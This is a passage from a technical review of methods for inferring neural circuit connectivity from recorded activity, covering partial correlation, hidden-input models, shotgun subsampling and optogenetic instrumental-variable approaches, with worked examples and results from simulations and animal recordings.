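Nobody knew the true wiring of either retina, but the wiring of a simulated network is known. The 2014 Connectomics Challenge was a public contest on simulated data. Each of its main networks had 1,000 neurons and about 15,000 directed connections, or 1.5% of those possible. Contestants received a simulated calcium signal for every neuron (a glow that rises when the neuron fires and then fades slowly) and had to rank all pairs by how likely they were to be connected.

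*Simple connectome inference from partial correlation statistics in calcium imaging* (Sutera, Joly and colleagues, 2014) describes the winning entry, which used partial correlation on cleaned-up signals. The table gives averages over the four main networks. The first score, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random true connection ranks above a random unconnected pair. The second, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average share of true connections among the top-ranked pairs. Guessing would score 0.5 on the first and about 0.015 on the second.

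| Method | ROC score | Precision-recall score |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation, raw signal | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Partial correlation, filtered signal | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Winning entry (tuned and averaged) | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Plain correlation, filtered signal | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Transfer entropy | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Random forests (GENIE3) | 0.89 | 0.23 |

Partial correlation clearly beat plain correlation, but only on a filtered signal. On the raw signal, it did worse than plain correlation on a filtered one. The filters sharpened the slow fluorescence into brief events. They also crudely corrected for common input by giving less weight to moments when much of the network was active, since a neuron may fire then simply because the others are firing.

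The contest ranked entries by the first score, which makes every entry look better than it is because there are so many unconnected pairs. The second score is a better guide to what a reader of the map would get. The winning map scored 0.40 on it and still contained many false connections. Partial correlation can't tell A → B from B → A, but this explains only part of the shortfall, since a perfect map without directions would have scored 0.79 on one of the networks. Sutera and colleagues also think their tuned version overfits the simulator. The test was also relatively easy because the data included every neuron.

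### False edges with every neuron recorded

Das and Fiete found that a mismatch between the fitted model and the real dynamics can create false edges even when every neuron is recorded. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits*, the neurons in their simulated network sat on a ring, and each had the same pattern of weights to its neighbours, shaped like a Mexican hat. A single number scaled all the weights without changing which neurons were connected. Weak weights gave something like a sensory circuit, and strong weights gave a memory circuit, which forms its own patterns of activity. The false edges appeared when the weights were strong, with a wide range of inference methods.

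The Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) calls such a mismatch inevitable in the real world. The lab's second note, *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020), adds that the bias persists however much data is used.

The earlier example in which A and B both respond to $\max(0, C)$ shows why mismatch and strong correlation are so harmful together. Removing only the linear influence of C misses the bend at zero in A and B alike, so both keep the same leftover $g(C)$. Their partial correlation is then

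$$r_{AB \cdot C} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g) + s^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of each unit's own noise and $\mathrm{Var}(g)$ is about 0.09. The earlier values, a plain correlation of 0.25 and a partial correlation of 0.08, were for $s^2 = 1$. With $s^2 = 0.1$ they are 0.77 and 0.48, and with $s^2 = 0.01$ they are 0.97 and 0.90. The error in the model is the same each time. What changes is how much independent variation A and B have to drown it out. Unlimited data would only fix these numbers more precisely, whereas a model with the right threshold would give zero in all three cases.

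A helps predict B in the regression because it carries information about C that the linear fit missed. In a strongly recurrent circuit, most neurons reflect the same few collective patterns, so almost any neuron can act as a proxy for another in this way.

The problem should be mild where correlations are weak, as they mostly are in the retina. *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) is consistent with this. Its method tolerated some departures from the assumed model but failed on a simulated network in which a few "command" neurons strongly drove the rest. Even its estimates of the weak connections in that network were wrong. The paper instead attributes the failure to highly synchronous activity, which leaves too few distinct patterns to learn from. A longer recording might eventually supply more patterns, but it would not correct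 errors caused by a wrong model.

Mismatch can also mean that the model is missing something. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* (2020) treats too little detail and hidden variables, such as unrecorded neurons and neuromodulators, as two forms of the same problem.

Das and Fiete propose changing the data instead of the model. The experimenter gives the whole circuit a simple suppressive push and records it just afterwards, while it is still far from its usual state. This probably helps because activity has not yet travelled round the loops often enough to rebuild the collective pattern, so early responses depend more on direct inputs. Medical Xpress quotes the paper as suggesting that, with enough such data, even simple correlation could do much better than sophisticated methods applied to the usual state. Strong injected noise may also help. In the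 example above, raising $s^2$ from 0.01 to 1 cuts the false edge from 0.90 to 0.08. The push is much easier than stimulating each neuron separately, but it is still an intervention, so the proposal implies that passive recordings of such circuits may not be enough.

Another response is to use a more flexible model. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (2025) trains a graph neural network to predict future spikes and learn the connections at the same time, with extra nodes representing unrecorded neurons. On simulated ring networks, it resolved spurious correlations better than standard methods. On recordings of mouse cells that track head direction, the inferred connections agreed with the theory of such circuits. This agreement is encouraging, but it does not test the inferred connections against the real wiring.

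Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, infer connections without assuming a detailed model. Synapses and cell membranes smooth their inputs, so a fast fluctuation weakens each time it passes from one neuron to the next. If one step weakens a fluctuation of frequency $\omega$ by a factor $\omega^{-p}$, two steps weaken it by $\omega^{-2p}$. A direct connection correlates a pair of neurons in one step, while a common input takes two, one to each neuron. At high enough frequencies, only the correlations from direct connections should therefore remain, even if the common input comes from an unrecorded cell. Using 5.6 hours of activity from 200 of 1,000 simulated spiking neurons, they reconstructed the strengths of both excitatory and inhibitory connections.

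That is a remarkable result for a recording that omits four fifths of the network, and it shows that blanket claims that inference from activity is impossible are too strong. But the proof assumes a stationary network whose neurons fire asynchronously, which excludes the kind of collective dynamics that made Das and Fiete's strong ring so difficult. Wakhloo and Mizera suspect that the method also works when the collective patterns change slowly. It also needs precise spike times, so a calcium signal would probably be too slow. The method has no obvious counterpart in a transformer, where signals do not lose their fast fluctuations between layers.

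### Good predictions and synaptic weights

Lynn tests how well the simplest of these models describes real neurons by fitting one logistic regression per neuron, with the other neurons' activity in the same time window as inputs. A greedy procedure adds inputs one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the uncertainty about the neuron's activity. It stops when the model also predicts how often the neuron is active together with each neuron left out. Lynn calls the relationships in this model "direct dependencies" because each input contributes separately, with no terms that combine inputs.

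In a recording of 1,485 neurons from the mouse hippocampus, the median neuron needed 214 inputs, which explained over 90% of its variability, measured as entropy. In 11,445 neurons from the visual cortex, 108 inputs explained 91%. In the worm *C. elegans*, 5 inputs explained 62%. The hippocampal models also predicted 99.85% of the correlations among three neurons, which Lynn had not used to fit them. In the salamander retina, inputs explained only about 30%, which Lynn attributes to ganglion cells getting most of their information from unrecorded photoreceptors.

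The fitted weights resemble synapses in that they are sparse, a few are far stronger than the rest, positive and negative ones are about equally common, and the weight from one neuron to another differs from the weight in the opposite direction. Lynn (whose paper appeared in *Nature Physics* in 2026 under a new title) warns that the weights may reflect signals outside the synapses or shared dependence on unobserved neurons, despite calling it "tempting" to read them as synaptic strengths. Lynn leaves open how they relate to actual wiring.

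After the fit, Lynn could remove nearly 90% of a typical neuron's inputs without losing much information about the neuron. If so many inputs are redundant, good prediction is weak evidence of which ones have a synapse onto it. A hidden driver that reaches hundreds of recorded neurons would also make each of them predictable from the others. The fitted weights are also strongly directed, so the guarantee of exact recovery doesn't cover them, because it applies to Ising models, whose couplings are symmetric.

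Safaai and Sabatini (2026), in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*, reply to Lynn on a related point. They accept that the models predict well but deny that this reveals how neurons combine their inputs. Suppose that the true response includes terms $G$ with strengths $\lambda$, and that the analyst fits only the terms $F$. For small $\lambda$, the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ differ from the true weights $\theta_0$ by

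$$\hat\theta - \theta_0 \approx I_{FF}^{-1}\, I_{FG}\, \lambda,$$

where $I_{FG}$ measures how the omitted terms vary together with the included ones in the recorded data, and $I_{FF}$ how the included ones vary among themselves. Unless $I_{FG}$ is zero, the omitted terms leak into the fitted weights. The formula does not depend on what was omitted. It could be a product of two inputs, a delayed effect or a hidden cause, and the same reasoning explains why the false edges of a mismatched model survive any amount of data.

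Leakage can be nearly complete. Safaai and Sabatini simulated a neuron with four pairs of inputs, in which a pair contributes only when exactly one of its members is active. No sum of separate contributions can express this rule. But if both members of a pair are rarely active together (0.5% of the time in the simulation), the rule looks the same as "at least one is active", which a sum expresses well. The direct model captured 91% of the information the inputs carried in that case, but almost none when every combination of inputs was equally common. A false edge can arise in a similar way. If neuron 3 fires exactly when neurons 1 and 2 both fire, then a cell that responds to 1 and 2 firing together looks the same in the recording as a cell that neuron 3 drives.

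Safaai and Sabatini then looked for leakage in Lynn's hippocampal data, using tables that list a neuron's firing probability for each of the eight states of three inputs. In 674 of 776 tables, a direct model accounted for at least half of the available information. When they gave all eight states equal weight and refitted the model, leaving the firing probabilities unchanged, it accounted for less than half in 324 of those 674 tables. This almost never happened with simulated neurons that added up their inputs. Safaai and Sabatini had picked tables where they expected leakage, so the proportion of about half can't be generalized to the whole hippocampus. The effect was smaller in the visual cortex.

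Safaai and Sabatini largely agree with Lynn that the weights should not be read as synapses. They write that a fitted weight is "not a causal synaptic parameter", and Lynn gives a milder warning. They disagree with Lynn about what good prediction implies for the neuron's response rule. Lynn could fairly answer that weighting all states equally gives great importance to states that almost never occur, since the rarest state in the typical table had a probability of 0.3%. This is a good defence for a description of normal activity but a weaker one for a circuit map, because silencing or stimulating a neuron can push the network into those rare states, and a map of causal influence has to be right about them too.

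## Models that estimate the unobserved input

A regression can only adjust for recorded causes. If a driver is missing, an analyst can still add a term for it to the model and estimate its activity from its effects on the recorded units. But a hidden driver and a direct connection can have the same effects. A correlation of 0.5 between units A and B is equally consistent with a hidden C that drives both and with an influence of A on B. Every method for hidden inputs therefore assumes some difference between the two, such as their timing or the number of units they reach, and the connections it infers are only as reliable as that assumption.

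### Shared noise in the retina

Vidne, Ahmadian and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling the impact of common noise inputs on the network activity*, studied the macaque retina, where Pillow and colleagues had modelled synchronous firing with couplings between cells. Recordings from inside pairs of neighbouring cells had given good reason to doubt those couplings. They showed strongly correlated synaptic input, but only weak direct coupling between ON cells (which respond to brightening) and none between OFF cells (which respond to darkening).

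Their model adds one term to the GLM:

$$\lambda_i(t) = \exp\Big(b_i + k_i \cdot s(t) + \sum_j J_{ij} \cdot h_j(t) + \sum_r M_{ir}\, q_r(t)\Big).$$

Each $q_r(t)$ is an unrecorded noise signal, and $M_{ir}$ is the strength of its input to cell $i$. The signals are independent of the stimulus and fluctuate over about 4 milliseconds. Fitting the model estimates noise that could have produced the recorded spikes. In one pair of cells, the estimated noise was high when both cells fired even though the stimulus was too weak to explain the spikes.

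Vidne and colleagues first took the same 27 cells as Pillow and colleagues and fitted them in pairs, with one noise signal per pair. The noise contributed more than the couplings in the large majority of pairs. They then fitted a model without couplings to a recording of 104 ON and 173 OFF cells. On a new stimulus, this model still reproduced the correlations between pairs and among triples of cells, so common noise could fully replace the couplings in accounting for the spike statistics.

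This conclusion depends on an assumed delay, however. Vidne and colleagues prevented each coupling from acting until 3 milliseconds after a spike, because a signal needs time to travel between cells. The synchrony is faster than that, so only the noise term could account for it. Delays as short as 0.8 milliseconds gave much the same result, but the model needed some delay. The version without couplings also has as many noise signals as cells, so its noise can have any pattern of correlation across the population. Its good fit shows that the model doesn't need couplings, but the cells may still have them. Recordings from inside the cells are still the better evidence that couplings are weak or absent. Models with couplings and models with common noise recovered the stimulus about equally well on pairs of cells, so decoding did not distinguish between them either.

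If the timing assumption is wrong, the model can confuse direct coupling with shared input. Gap junctions (direct electrical contacts between cells) can act in under a millisecond, and the model would treat their effect as shared noise. It could also attribute the effect of a slowly changing hidden input to the couplings, which help to account for slower synchrony in the pairwise model. Even if the assumption holds, many different matrices $M$ imply the same noise correlations. The fit estimates how much noise two cells share but can't identify the sources, so Vidne and colleagues warn against reading $M$ as a map of connections.

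### Splitting the precision matrix

Chandrasekaran and colleagues rely on how widely a hidden input spreads instead of on its timing. By the hidden-unit formula, the precision matrix of the recorded units is $S - L$, where $S$ contains the entries that a complete recording would have given and $L$ is the effect of hiding the other units. They estimate both at once by minimising

$$-\ell(S - L) + \lambda\,\big(\gamma\, \lVert S \rVert_1 + \mathrm{tr}\, L\big).$$

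Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the data under a normal distribution. The norm $\lVert S \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $S$, so penalising it favours a matrix with many zeros. The trace $\mathrm{tr}\,L$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $L$, and penalising it favours a low rank because $L$ is constrained to have no negative eigenvalues. $\gamma$ sets how heavily edges are penalised relative to hidden drivers.

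A small calculation shows when this works. Suppose that one hidden unit drives $n$ recorded units equally and that these have no connections among themselves. The recorded precision matrix then has the form $I - aJ$, where $J$ is a matrix of ones and $a$ depends on the strength of the driver. One way to describe it is to put everything in $S$, with a false edge between every pair. The other is to set $S = I$ and $L = aJ$, with no edges at all. Both fit the data equally well, so the penalty decides between them. The first costs more than the second by

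$$\lambda\, a\, n\,\big[\gamma\,(n - 2) - 1\big].$$

The method therefore selects the hidden driver only if the driver reaches more than $2 + 1/\gamma$ recorded units, regardless of its strength. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the driver must reach at least 13 units. If it reaches only two, no value of $\gamma$ removes the false edge.

Ordinary partial correlation also does worst when a hidden input drives only two units, because it leaves a strong false edge between them. An input that drives 100 units leaves many false edges, but each is tiny. Separating out a low-rank part removes these weak edges, which matters when the recording is long enough to detect them, but it does little about a strong false edge from an input with few targets.

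Chandrasekaran and colleagues give two general conditions for a unique split. Each recorded unit must have few direct links, and the effect of the hidden units must spread over many recorded ones. They measure how concentrated the hidden effect is with a number $\xi$, which is 1 if the effect is concentrated on a single unit and can fall to roughly $\sqrt{h/p}$ for $h$ hidden and $p$ recorded units if it is spread evenly. If no row of $S$ has more than $d$ nonzero entries, the split is locally unique whenever $d\,\xi < 1/2$. For a layer of 16,384 features with 100 hidden drivers, $\xi$ is at best about 0.08, so the condition guarantees local uniqueness for up to about six nonzero entries per row. Rows with more entries may still allow a unique split. Their proof that the method finds the correct split from data requires a stricter condition and a sample size that grows in proportion to $p$.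 Without hidden variables, a sample size that grows with $\log p$ can be enough.

When the first condition fails, the method can mistake a densely connected group of units for the targets of a hidden driver. Shared targets make such failures likely because $S$, the matrix from a complete recording, still contains every edge that the collider effect creates. In the earlier example, 100 independent units drive one recorded target, which gives a block of $S$ with no zeros. Even a perfect split would leave the 4,950 false edges between those units in the map.

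In *Discussion*, a published reply, Giraud and Tsybakov (2012) object that nobody can check the conditions on a given data set. They also simulated random sparse networks of 30 variables, hid three of them and drew 30 samples. Adding a low-rank part to a regression method did not significantly change how well it found the true edges. The test was harsh, with barely more samples than recorded variables, and it used their own variant of the estimator. Each hidden variable also probably had few neighbours because the networks were sparse, so the second condition may well have failed.

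Results on real neurons are more encouraging. In *Improved Estimation and Interpretation of Correlations in Neural Circuits*, Yatsenko, Josić and colleagues (2015) recorded nearly every cell in small volumes of mouse visual cortex, 150 to 350 cells at a time. They compared several covariance estimators by how well each predicted held-out data. The sparse-plus-latent estimator consistently performed better than estimators with only sparse links or only shared factors. In simulations, the estimator whose structure matched the true one had performed best, so this result suggests that the cortical activity has both components.

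It does not show that the sparse links are synapses. The positive links became much rarer with distance and with differences in the cells' preferred orientations, as expected of local excitatory connections. But many other links were negative, although the ordinary correlations were mostly positive. Yatsenko and colleagues suggest that the negative links may reflect inhibition, but the collider effect also produces negative partial correlations, and these links depended less on distance and preferred orientation.

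### Recording different subsets in turn

The previous methods infer the activity of unobserved units. When few units are observed, there may be too little information to do this, and even a directed regression can give little more than the original correlations. *Statistically inferred neuronal connections in subsampled neural networks* (2024) tested this on simulated spiking neurons with known wiring. In both random networks and networks with balanced excitation and inhibition, the inferred connections strongly tracked the covariances between spike trains when many neurons were unobserved or connections were weak. Although the model allowed only past spikes to affect present ones, its connections could still reflect relationships that were not causal.

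A linear regression shows how this can happen. Let $\Sigma^{(0)}$ be the covariance matrix of the recorded neurons at one moment and $\Sigma^{(1)}$ the matrix of covariances between their activity and that of one step earlier. The fitted weights are

$$W = \Sigma^{(1)} \big(\Sigma^{(0)}\big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse adjusts for the other recorded neurons. If there are few of them and they correlate weakly, $\Sigma^{(0)}$ is nearly diagonal, and each weight is just a delayed covariance divided by a variance. Restricting the model to past spikes doesn't prevent the error either, because if a hidden cell's input reaches A slightly earlier than B, A's past activity predicts B's.

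Inference can work better when more of the network is recorded. Gupta, Neveu and Byrne (2026), in *Graph neural network approach for inferring neuronal connectivity*, report that their method remained robust with 20% or 40% of neurons hidden. At those proportions, most of the neurons that could be common inputs are still recorded. The result also may not extend to networks in which one hidden neuron drives many of the others.

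Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data*, propose changing the experiment to record different subsets of neurons over time. A microscope that can record only a fifth of a network at a useful speed can switch to a different fifth every few minutes. Over a long session, the data then include every neuron and every pair of neurons. The term "shotgun" comes from shotgun sequencing, which assembles a genome from many short overlapping fragments.

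A standard regression needs the activity of all neurons at every time step. Soudry and colleagues avoid this requirement by approximating the likelihood of a spiking model. The approximation treats the summed input to each neuron as normally distributed, which is reasonable if many neurons contribute. The likelihood then depends on the spikes only through the firing rates and the pairwise covariances, at the same time step and one step apart. Each covariance can be estimated from the periods when both neurons were recorded, so the analyst doesn't have to fill in the missing spikes. Filling them in by simulation took far longer and did not improve the estimates.

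To demonstrate the benefit, they simulated 50 neurons, of which 16 had no connections to one another but shared many inputs from the other 34. When they recorded only those 16, they inferred false connections that persisted through 500 million time steps. Recording 16 neurons at a time from across the whole network avoided these errors with the same number of observations.

In a more realistic simulation of 50 neurons over 5.5 hours, the estimated weights had a correlation of 0.84 with the true ones even when only two neurons were on record at any moment. Just four of 448 nonzero weights had the wrong sign. Larger networks were harder. With 1,000 neurons and the same recording time, the method detected 99.9% of excitatory connections of about median strength when it had all 1,000 on record at once. This fell to 35% with a fifth of them on record at a time and 16% with a tenth. The time needed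 for a given accuracy grows roughly as

$$T \propto \frac{N}{p^2 m^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons, $p$ the fraction on record at any moment and $m$ the mean firing rate. The square of $p$ appears because both members of a pair have to be on record together, so halving the fraction quadruples the recording time.

The design works only if every pair of neurons is eventually recorded together, the wiring stays the same throughout and the recording schedule is unrelated to the activity. A microscope that sweeps slowly across the tissue fails the first requirement because it never records distant neurons together. Cells that are never recorded remain hidden common inputs. The simulation with 1,000 neurons also had 200 that never appeared in the data, and these had little effect. Soudry and colleagues acknowledge, however, that stronger common inputs may require latent variables as well.

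Zhang and Takahashi (2026), in *SPIDER*, apply the same idea to whole brains. They combine 43 recording sessions from 12 laboratories, with each session covering only some regions, into one directed map of 50 areas of the mouse brain. For each pair of areas, they use the sessions that include both to estimate how their activity covaries at each frequency. They compute directed influences only after assembling these estimates into a full matrix. The strongest influences matched known anatomical projections well, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.9.

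Some pairs of areas were never recorded in the same session. To estimate their covariances, Zhang and Takahashi assume that a few shared sources account for most of the activity, so that the covariance matrix is close to low rank. This is plausible, but using the estimates to find direct connections is risky. A link peculiar to two such areas would have little effect on the other entries, so the estimated value would mostly reflect shared activity. Combining data from different animals also requires their brains to work in nearly the same way.

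### Newer models of directed influence

The Ising models in the previous section had symmetric couplings. A kinetic Ising model adds direction by making each neuron's state depend on the states one step earlier:

$$P\big(s_i(t) = 1\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-H_i(t)}}, \qquad H_i(t) = h_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\, s_j(t-1).$$

Usually $s_i(t)$ is 1 if neuron $i$ fired in time window $t$. *Latent kinetic Ising models of neural spike trains* (Ghio and Saad, 2026) makes it a hidden state instead. A neuron fires at a high rate in its active state and at a low rate in its inactive state, with a pause and a gradual recovery after each spike. This separates the neuron's own recovery from the influence of other neurons, which ordinary time windows can confuse. When tested on spikes from a simulated network whose dynamics differed from the model's, the model recovered the sparse connection structure and correctly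 classified every neuron as excitatory or inhibitory.

The "latent" states in this model are hidden states of recorded neurons. The model has no variable for an unrecorded cell, although Ghio and Saad cite earlier kinetic Ising models that include one. It assumes that the neurons' next states are independent given all their current states. An unrecorded cell that drives two of the neurons breaks this assumption. If that cell's activity lasts longer than one time step, the state of one target helps predict the next state of the other, and fitting the model can then produce a coupling between them.

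Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, treat unrecorded neurons more explicitly. They studied calcium recordings from 21 *C. elegans* worms, taken four times a second, and assumed that

$$x_{t+1} = g(x_t, x_{t-1}, \dots) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $x_t$ lists the activity of all neurons, $g$ is an unknown smooth function and $\varepsilon_t$ is normal noise. The aim is to find the derivatives of $g$. In the simplest case, with one step of memory, $D_{ij}$ is the average effect of a small change in neuron $j$ now on neuron $i$ a quarter of a second later.

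They get these derivatives from the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density. A neural network can learn the score from data by learning to remove added noise, as diffusion models for images do. Let $u_t$ be the part of the score that belongs to $x_t$ and $u_{t+1}$ the part that belongs to $x_{t+1}$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}\, u_t^{\top}\big] = -\,\Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1} D,$$

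where $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The advantage over a GLM is that nobody has to specify the form of $g$, which avoids one source of the mismatch errors described earlier. For influences over longer delays, the method also includes all the moments in between, so that it does not count a short-delay effect twice.

The formula works only if the noise is additive and independent. For example, a hidden input might give two neurons noise with a correlation of 0.5, while a third neuron drives the first with strength 1 and has no effect on the second. If each noise term has variance 1, the formula estimates the third neuron's influence as 1.33 on the first neuron and −0.67 on the second. The connection to the second neuron is false, yet its estimated strength is half that of the real connection, even though the third neuron receives none of the hidden input.

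Missing neurons cause another error. Kinger and colleagues prove that with some neurons unrecorded, the method estimates the true derivatives, averaged over the hidden activity, plus a bias that depends on how the hidden neurons correlate with the recorded ones. The linear case shows the form of this bias. If recorded activity $x_O$ and hidden activity $x_H$ affect the next recorded state through matrices $A$ and $B$, the best linear prediction from $x_O$ alone uses

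$$A + B\,\Sigma_{HO}\,\Sigma_{OO}^{-1}$$

instead of $A$. The second term disappears if the hidden neurons have no effect on the recorded ones or if their activity is uncorrelated with the recorded activity. Otherwise it adds false influences and distorts real ones. Knowing the formula does not make it possible to subtract the bias, because both $B$ and $\Sigma_{HO}$ involve neurons that nobody recorded.

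Kinger and colleagues argue that the bias is small in *C. elegans*. The worm has only 302 neurons, and their data cover 189 in the head. Individual recordings miss some of these, but each neuron appears in 12 to 20 of the worms, and the wiring varies little from one worm to another. Combining recordings across worms is therefore much like the shotgun design, and it also requires the worms to share a circuit. The coverage is unusually good, but it still leaves out more than a third of the nervous system, and a few influential cells among the missing ones could have a disproportionate effect.

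The inferred connections matched independent maps of the worm's wiring better than those from existing methods did, which supports using the approach to find candidate connections. But agreement with anatomy is an imperfect check on causal influence, because in many of the worm's wired pairs, stimulating one neuron produces no measurable response in the other. Synapses also act within tens of milliseconds, so a signal can pass through several neurons between one image and the next. An indirect influence can therefore look direct even if every neuron is recorded.

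## Stimulating and silencing neurons to test a connection

An experimenter who controls a neuron's activity does not have to estimate its hidden inputs. Suppose that an unrecorded unit C drives both X and Y, and that X may also drive Y with strength $\beta$:

$$X = C + e_X, \qquad Y = \beta X + C + e_Y.$$

With the same unit variances as before, a regression of Y on X gives a slope of $\beta + 0.5$, and the 0.5 comes entirely from C. If the experimenter instead sets X by tossing a coin, C no longer influences X. The slope is then $\beta$, however many hidden inputs X normally has.

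Stimulation rarely sets a real neuron's activity in this way. Light or injected current adds an input, Z, to those the neuron already receives, so $X = C + Z + e_X$. If Z has variance $v$, the slope is $\beta + 1/(2 + v)$. A stimulus that varies as much as the neuron's natural activity ($v = 2$) therefore only halves the false part of the slope. *A causal inference approach of monosynapses from spike trains* (2024) reports the same problem in two simulated spiking neurons that shared an input but were not connected. Strong correlations persisted under both injected current and light, even with firing rates matched across conditions. If stimulation had set the activity, the correlations would have vanished.

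### The stimulus as an instrument

One solution is to relate Y to the stimulus instead of to X. The experimenter chose Z without regard to C, so if Y changes with Z, C can't be the reason. Economists call Z an instrumental variable, or instrument. Write $Y = \beta X + U$, where U is everything else that affects Y, and compare the average trial with the stimulus ($Z = 1$) and without it ($Z = 0$):

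$$\mathbb{E}[Y|1] - \mathbb{E}[Y|0] = \beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X|1] - \mathbb{E}[X|0]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[U|1] - \mathbb{E}[U|0]\big).$$

The last bracket is zero if the stimulus is unrelated to U. Dividing by the change in X then gives the Wald estimator:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y|1] - \mathbb{E}[Y|0]}{\mathbb{E}[X|1] - \mathbb{E}[X|0]}.$$

In an invented example, the stimulus raises the probability that X fires from 0.2 to 0.3 and the probability that Y fires from 0.10 to 0.15. The estimate is $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$, so an extra spike in X raises the probability of a spike in Y by 0.5. Using the change in Y alone would give an effect of 0.05, which is ten times too small because the stimulus added a spike to X in only a tenth of the trials.

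The method requires that the stimulus changes X, shares no causes with Y, and affects Y only through X, which is the hardest of the three requirements to meet.

### When the light reaches many neurons

Optogenetics uses genetic modification to make neurons respond to light. Lepperød and colleagues studied its widefield form, in which an optical fibre lights a whole patch of tissue. Light intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance from the fibre, but the number of neurons at that distance rises with the square. The current that light produces in each neuron falls more slowly than the intensity, so the increase in the number of neurons outweighs the drop in current, and the total activation is greater half a millimetre from the fibre than a tenth of a millimetre away.

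The Wald estimator fails because the other illuminated neurons are part of U. In the invented example, if X has no effect on Y but the light also excites another neuron that drives Y, Y's firing could still rise from 0.10 to 0.15. That would give the same estimate of 0.5 for X's effect.

Correlation can also wrongly suggest a connection when light stimulates several neurons at once. Lepperød and colleagues simulated three neurons in which light excited A and B, but only B drove C. Suppose, for illustration, that the light is on in a tenth of all time windows, and that A and B each fire with probability 0.5 when it is on and 0.02 when it is off. A spike in B raises the probability of a spike in C by 0.4. The probability that C fires is then 0.13 higher after a spike in A than after no spike in A, because a spike in A usually means that the light was on and that B may have fired as well.

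Analyzing only windows with the light on would remove this error if A and B were otherwise independent, but real neurons share slow changes in excitability. When the whole network is more excitable, A and B are both more likely to respond to the light, and C is more likely to fire for other reasons. In the simulation, a regression restricted to the stimulated trials still showed a false influence of A on C.

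### Spikes that the light could not evoke

Lepperød and colleagues used the refractory period as an instrument that affects one neuron at a time. For a few milliseconds after a spike, a neuron can't fire again, however strong the light. If X happens to fire just before a pulse, the pulse excites the other neurons as usual but not X. Comparing these trials with the rest shows how much Y depends on X's response. This instrument lowers X's firing instead of raising it, but the Wald estimator works the same way.

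The timing of single spikes is hard to predict, so whether X is refractory at a given pulse is close to random. It is not entirely random, because X is more likely to have just fired when the network is busy, and Y is then more active too. To correct for this, Lepperød and colleagues added another technique from economics, difference in differences. It compares how much Y changed in the two kinds of trial, instead of how active Y was. Let $\Delta$ be the activity in a 2-millisecond window minus that in the window before. The estimate is

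$$\hat\beta = \frac{\Delta Y_{\text{free}} - \Delta Y_{\text{refractory}}}{\Delta X_{\text{free}} - \Delta X_{\text{refractory}}}.$$

The table shows the calculation with invented firing probabilities. Each pair gives the probability in the earlier window and then in the later one. Y's windows start 2 milliseconds after X's to allow for the delay between the neurons. Y's probability starts slightly higher in refractory trials because the network is busier, and the light raises it by 0.05 through other neurons in every trial.

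| | X free to fire | X refractory | Later window only | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 → 0.5 | 1 → 0 | | |
| Y, no influence from X | 0.04 → 0.09 | 0.06 → 0.11 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Y, influence of 0.2 from X | 0.04 → 0.19 | 0.26 → 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The instrument alone gives slightly low estimates, and the correction removes the error. The same happened in the three-neuron simulation, where the instrument alone estimated a small negative influence of A on C and the combined method gave an estimate near zero. The correction assumes that without X, Y would have changed equally in both kinds of trial.

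In larger simulated networks, the combined method estimated excitatory connections more accurately than correlation or regression did. Its errors grew with the strength of the shared excitatory input, the number of neurons and the proportion excited by the light. Correlation seemed to improve under strong shared input only because its estimates all shrank towards zero. For inhibitory connections, ordinary regression with difference in differences did better than the instrument. Lepperød and colleagues suggest that inhibition is hard to measure because it can only prevent spikes, and neurons are silent most of the time.

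The method also needs about a million pulses to converge, which would take 14 hours of continuous stimulation at the simulated average of one pulse every 50 milliseconds. Lepperød and colleagues conclude that it is better suited to small or sparsely connected systems, or to experiments that excite perhaps ten neurons, than to densely stimulated mammalian cortex. They had no recordings with known connections to test it on, so the evidence for it comes entirely from simulation.

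### Stimulating chosen neurons

Two-photon stimulation avoids much of this problem by focusing light on chosen cells. *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* (2024) uses it to estimate a matrix $H$, where $Hu$ is each neuron's total response over time to a brief stimulus $u$. But the animal's head usually has to be fixed in place, and the method is slow to scale up. *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps* (2026) calls systematic causal mapping an open challenge, because the number of possible target groups grows combinatorially and each stimulation adds to heating, light damage and bleaching. It proposes choosing each stimulation based on the previous results.

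In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) propose driving selected fly neurons with independently flickering lasers and using each laser as an instrumental variable. They simulated two unconnected neurons with a slowly drifting shared input. Regression indicated a false connection no matter how much data was used, while the instrumental-variable estimate converged to zero. Knowing the wiring could also reduce the amount of data needed.

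The estimate converged very slowly in a simulation of the whole fly brain, with over 120,000 neurons. Most of the error came from unconnected pairs, since only about 0.01% of pairs in the fly form a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues therefore assumed that neurons without a synapse probably don't affect each other directly, though they would revise this given enough data. This cut the error at least tenfold. But they had built the simulated influences from a distorted copy of the wiring diagram, so the improvement in a real fly depends on how closely neurons' influence on each other follows the wiring.

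### What the worm atlas found

Randi and colleagues tested for connections in *C. elegans*, whose wiring is known, by stimulating neurons one at a time. They measured 23,433 pairs and compared each neuron's responses with its activity in recordings without stimulation. Of these pairs, 1,310, or 6%, passed their test for a connection. The other 94% cannot all be counted as unconnected, because many of them also failed a separate test for pairs with reliably little or no response.

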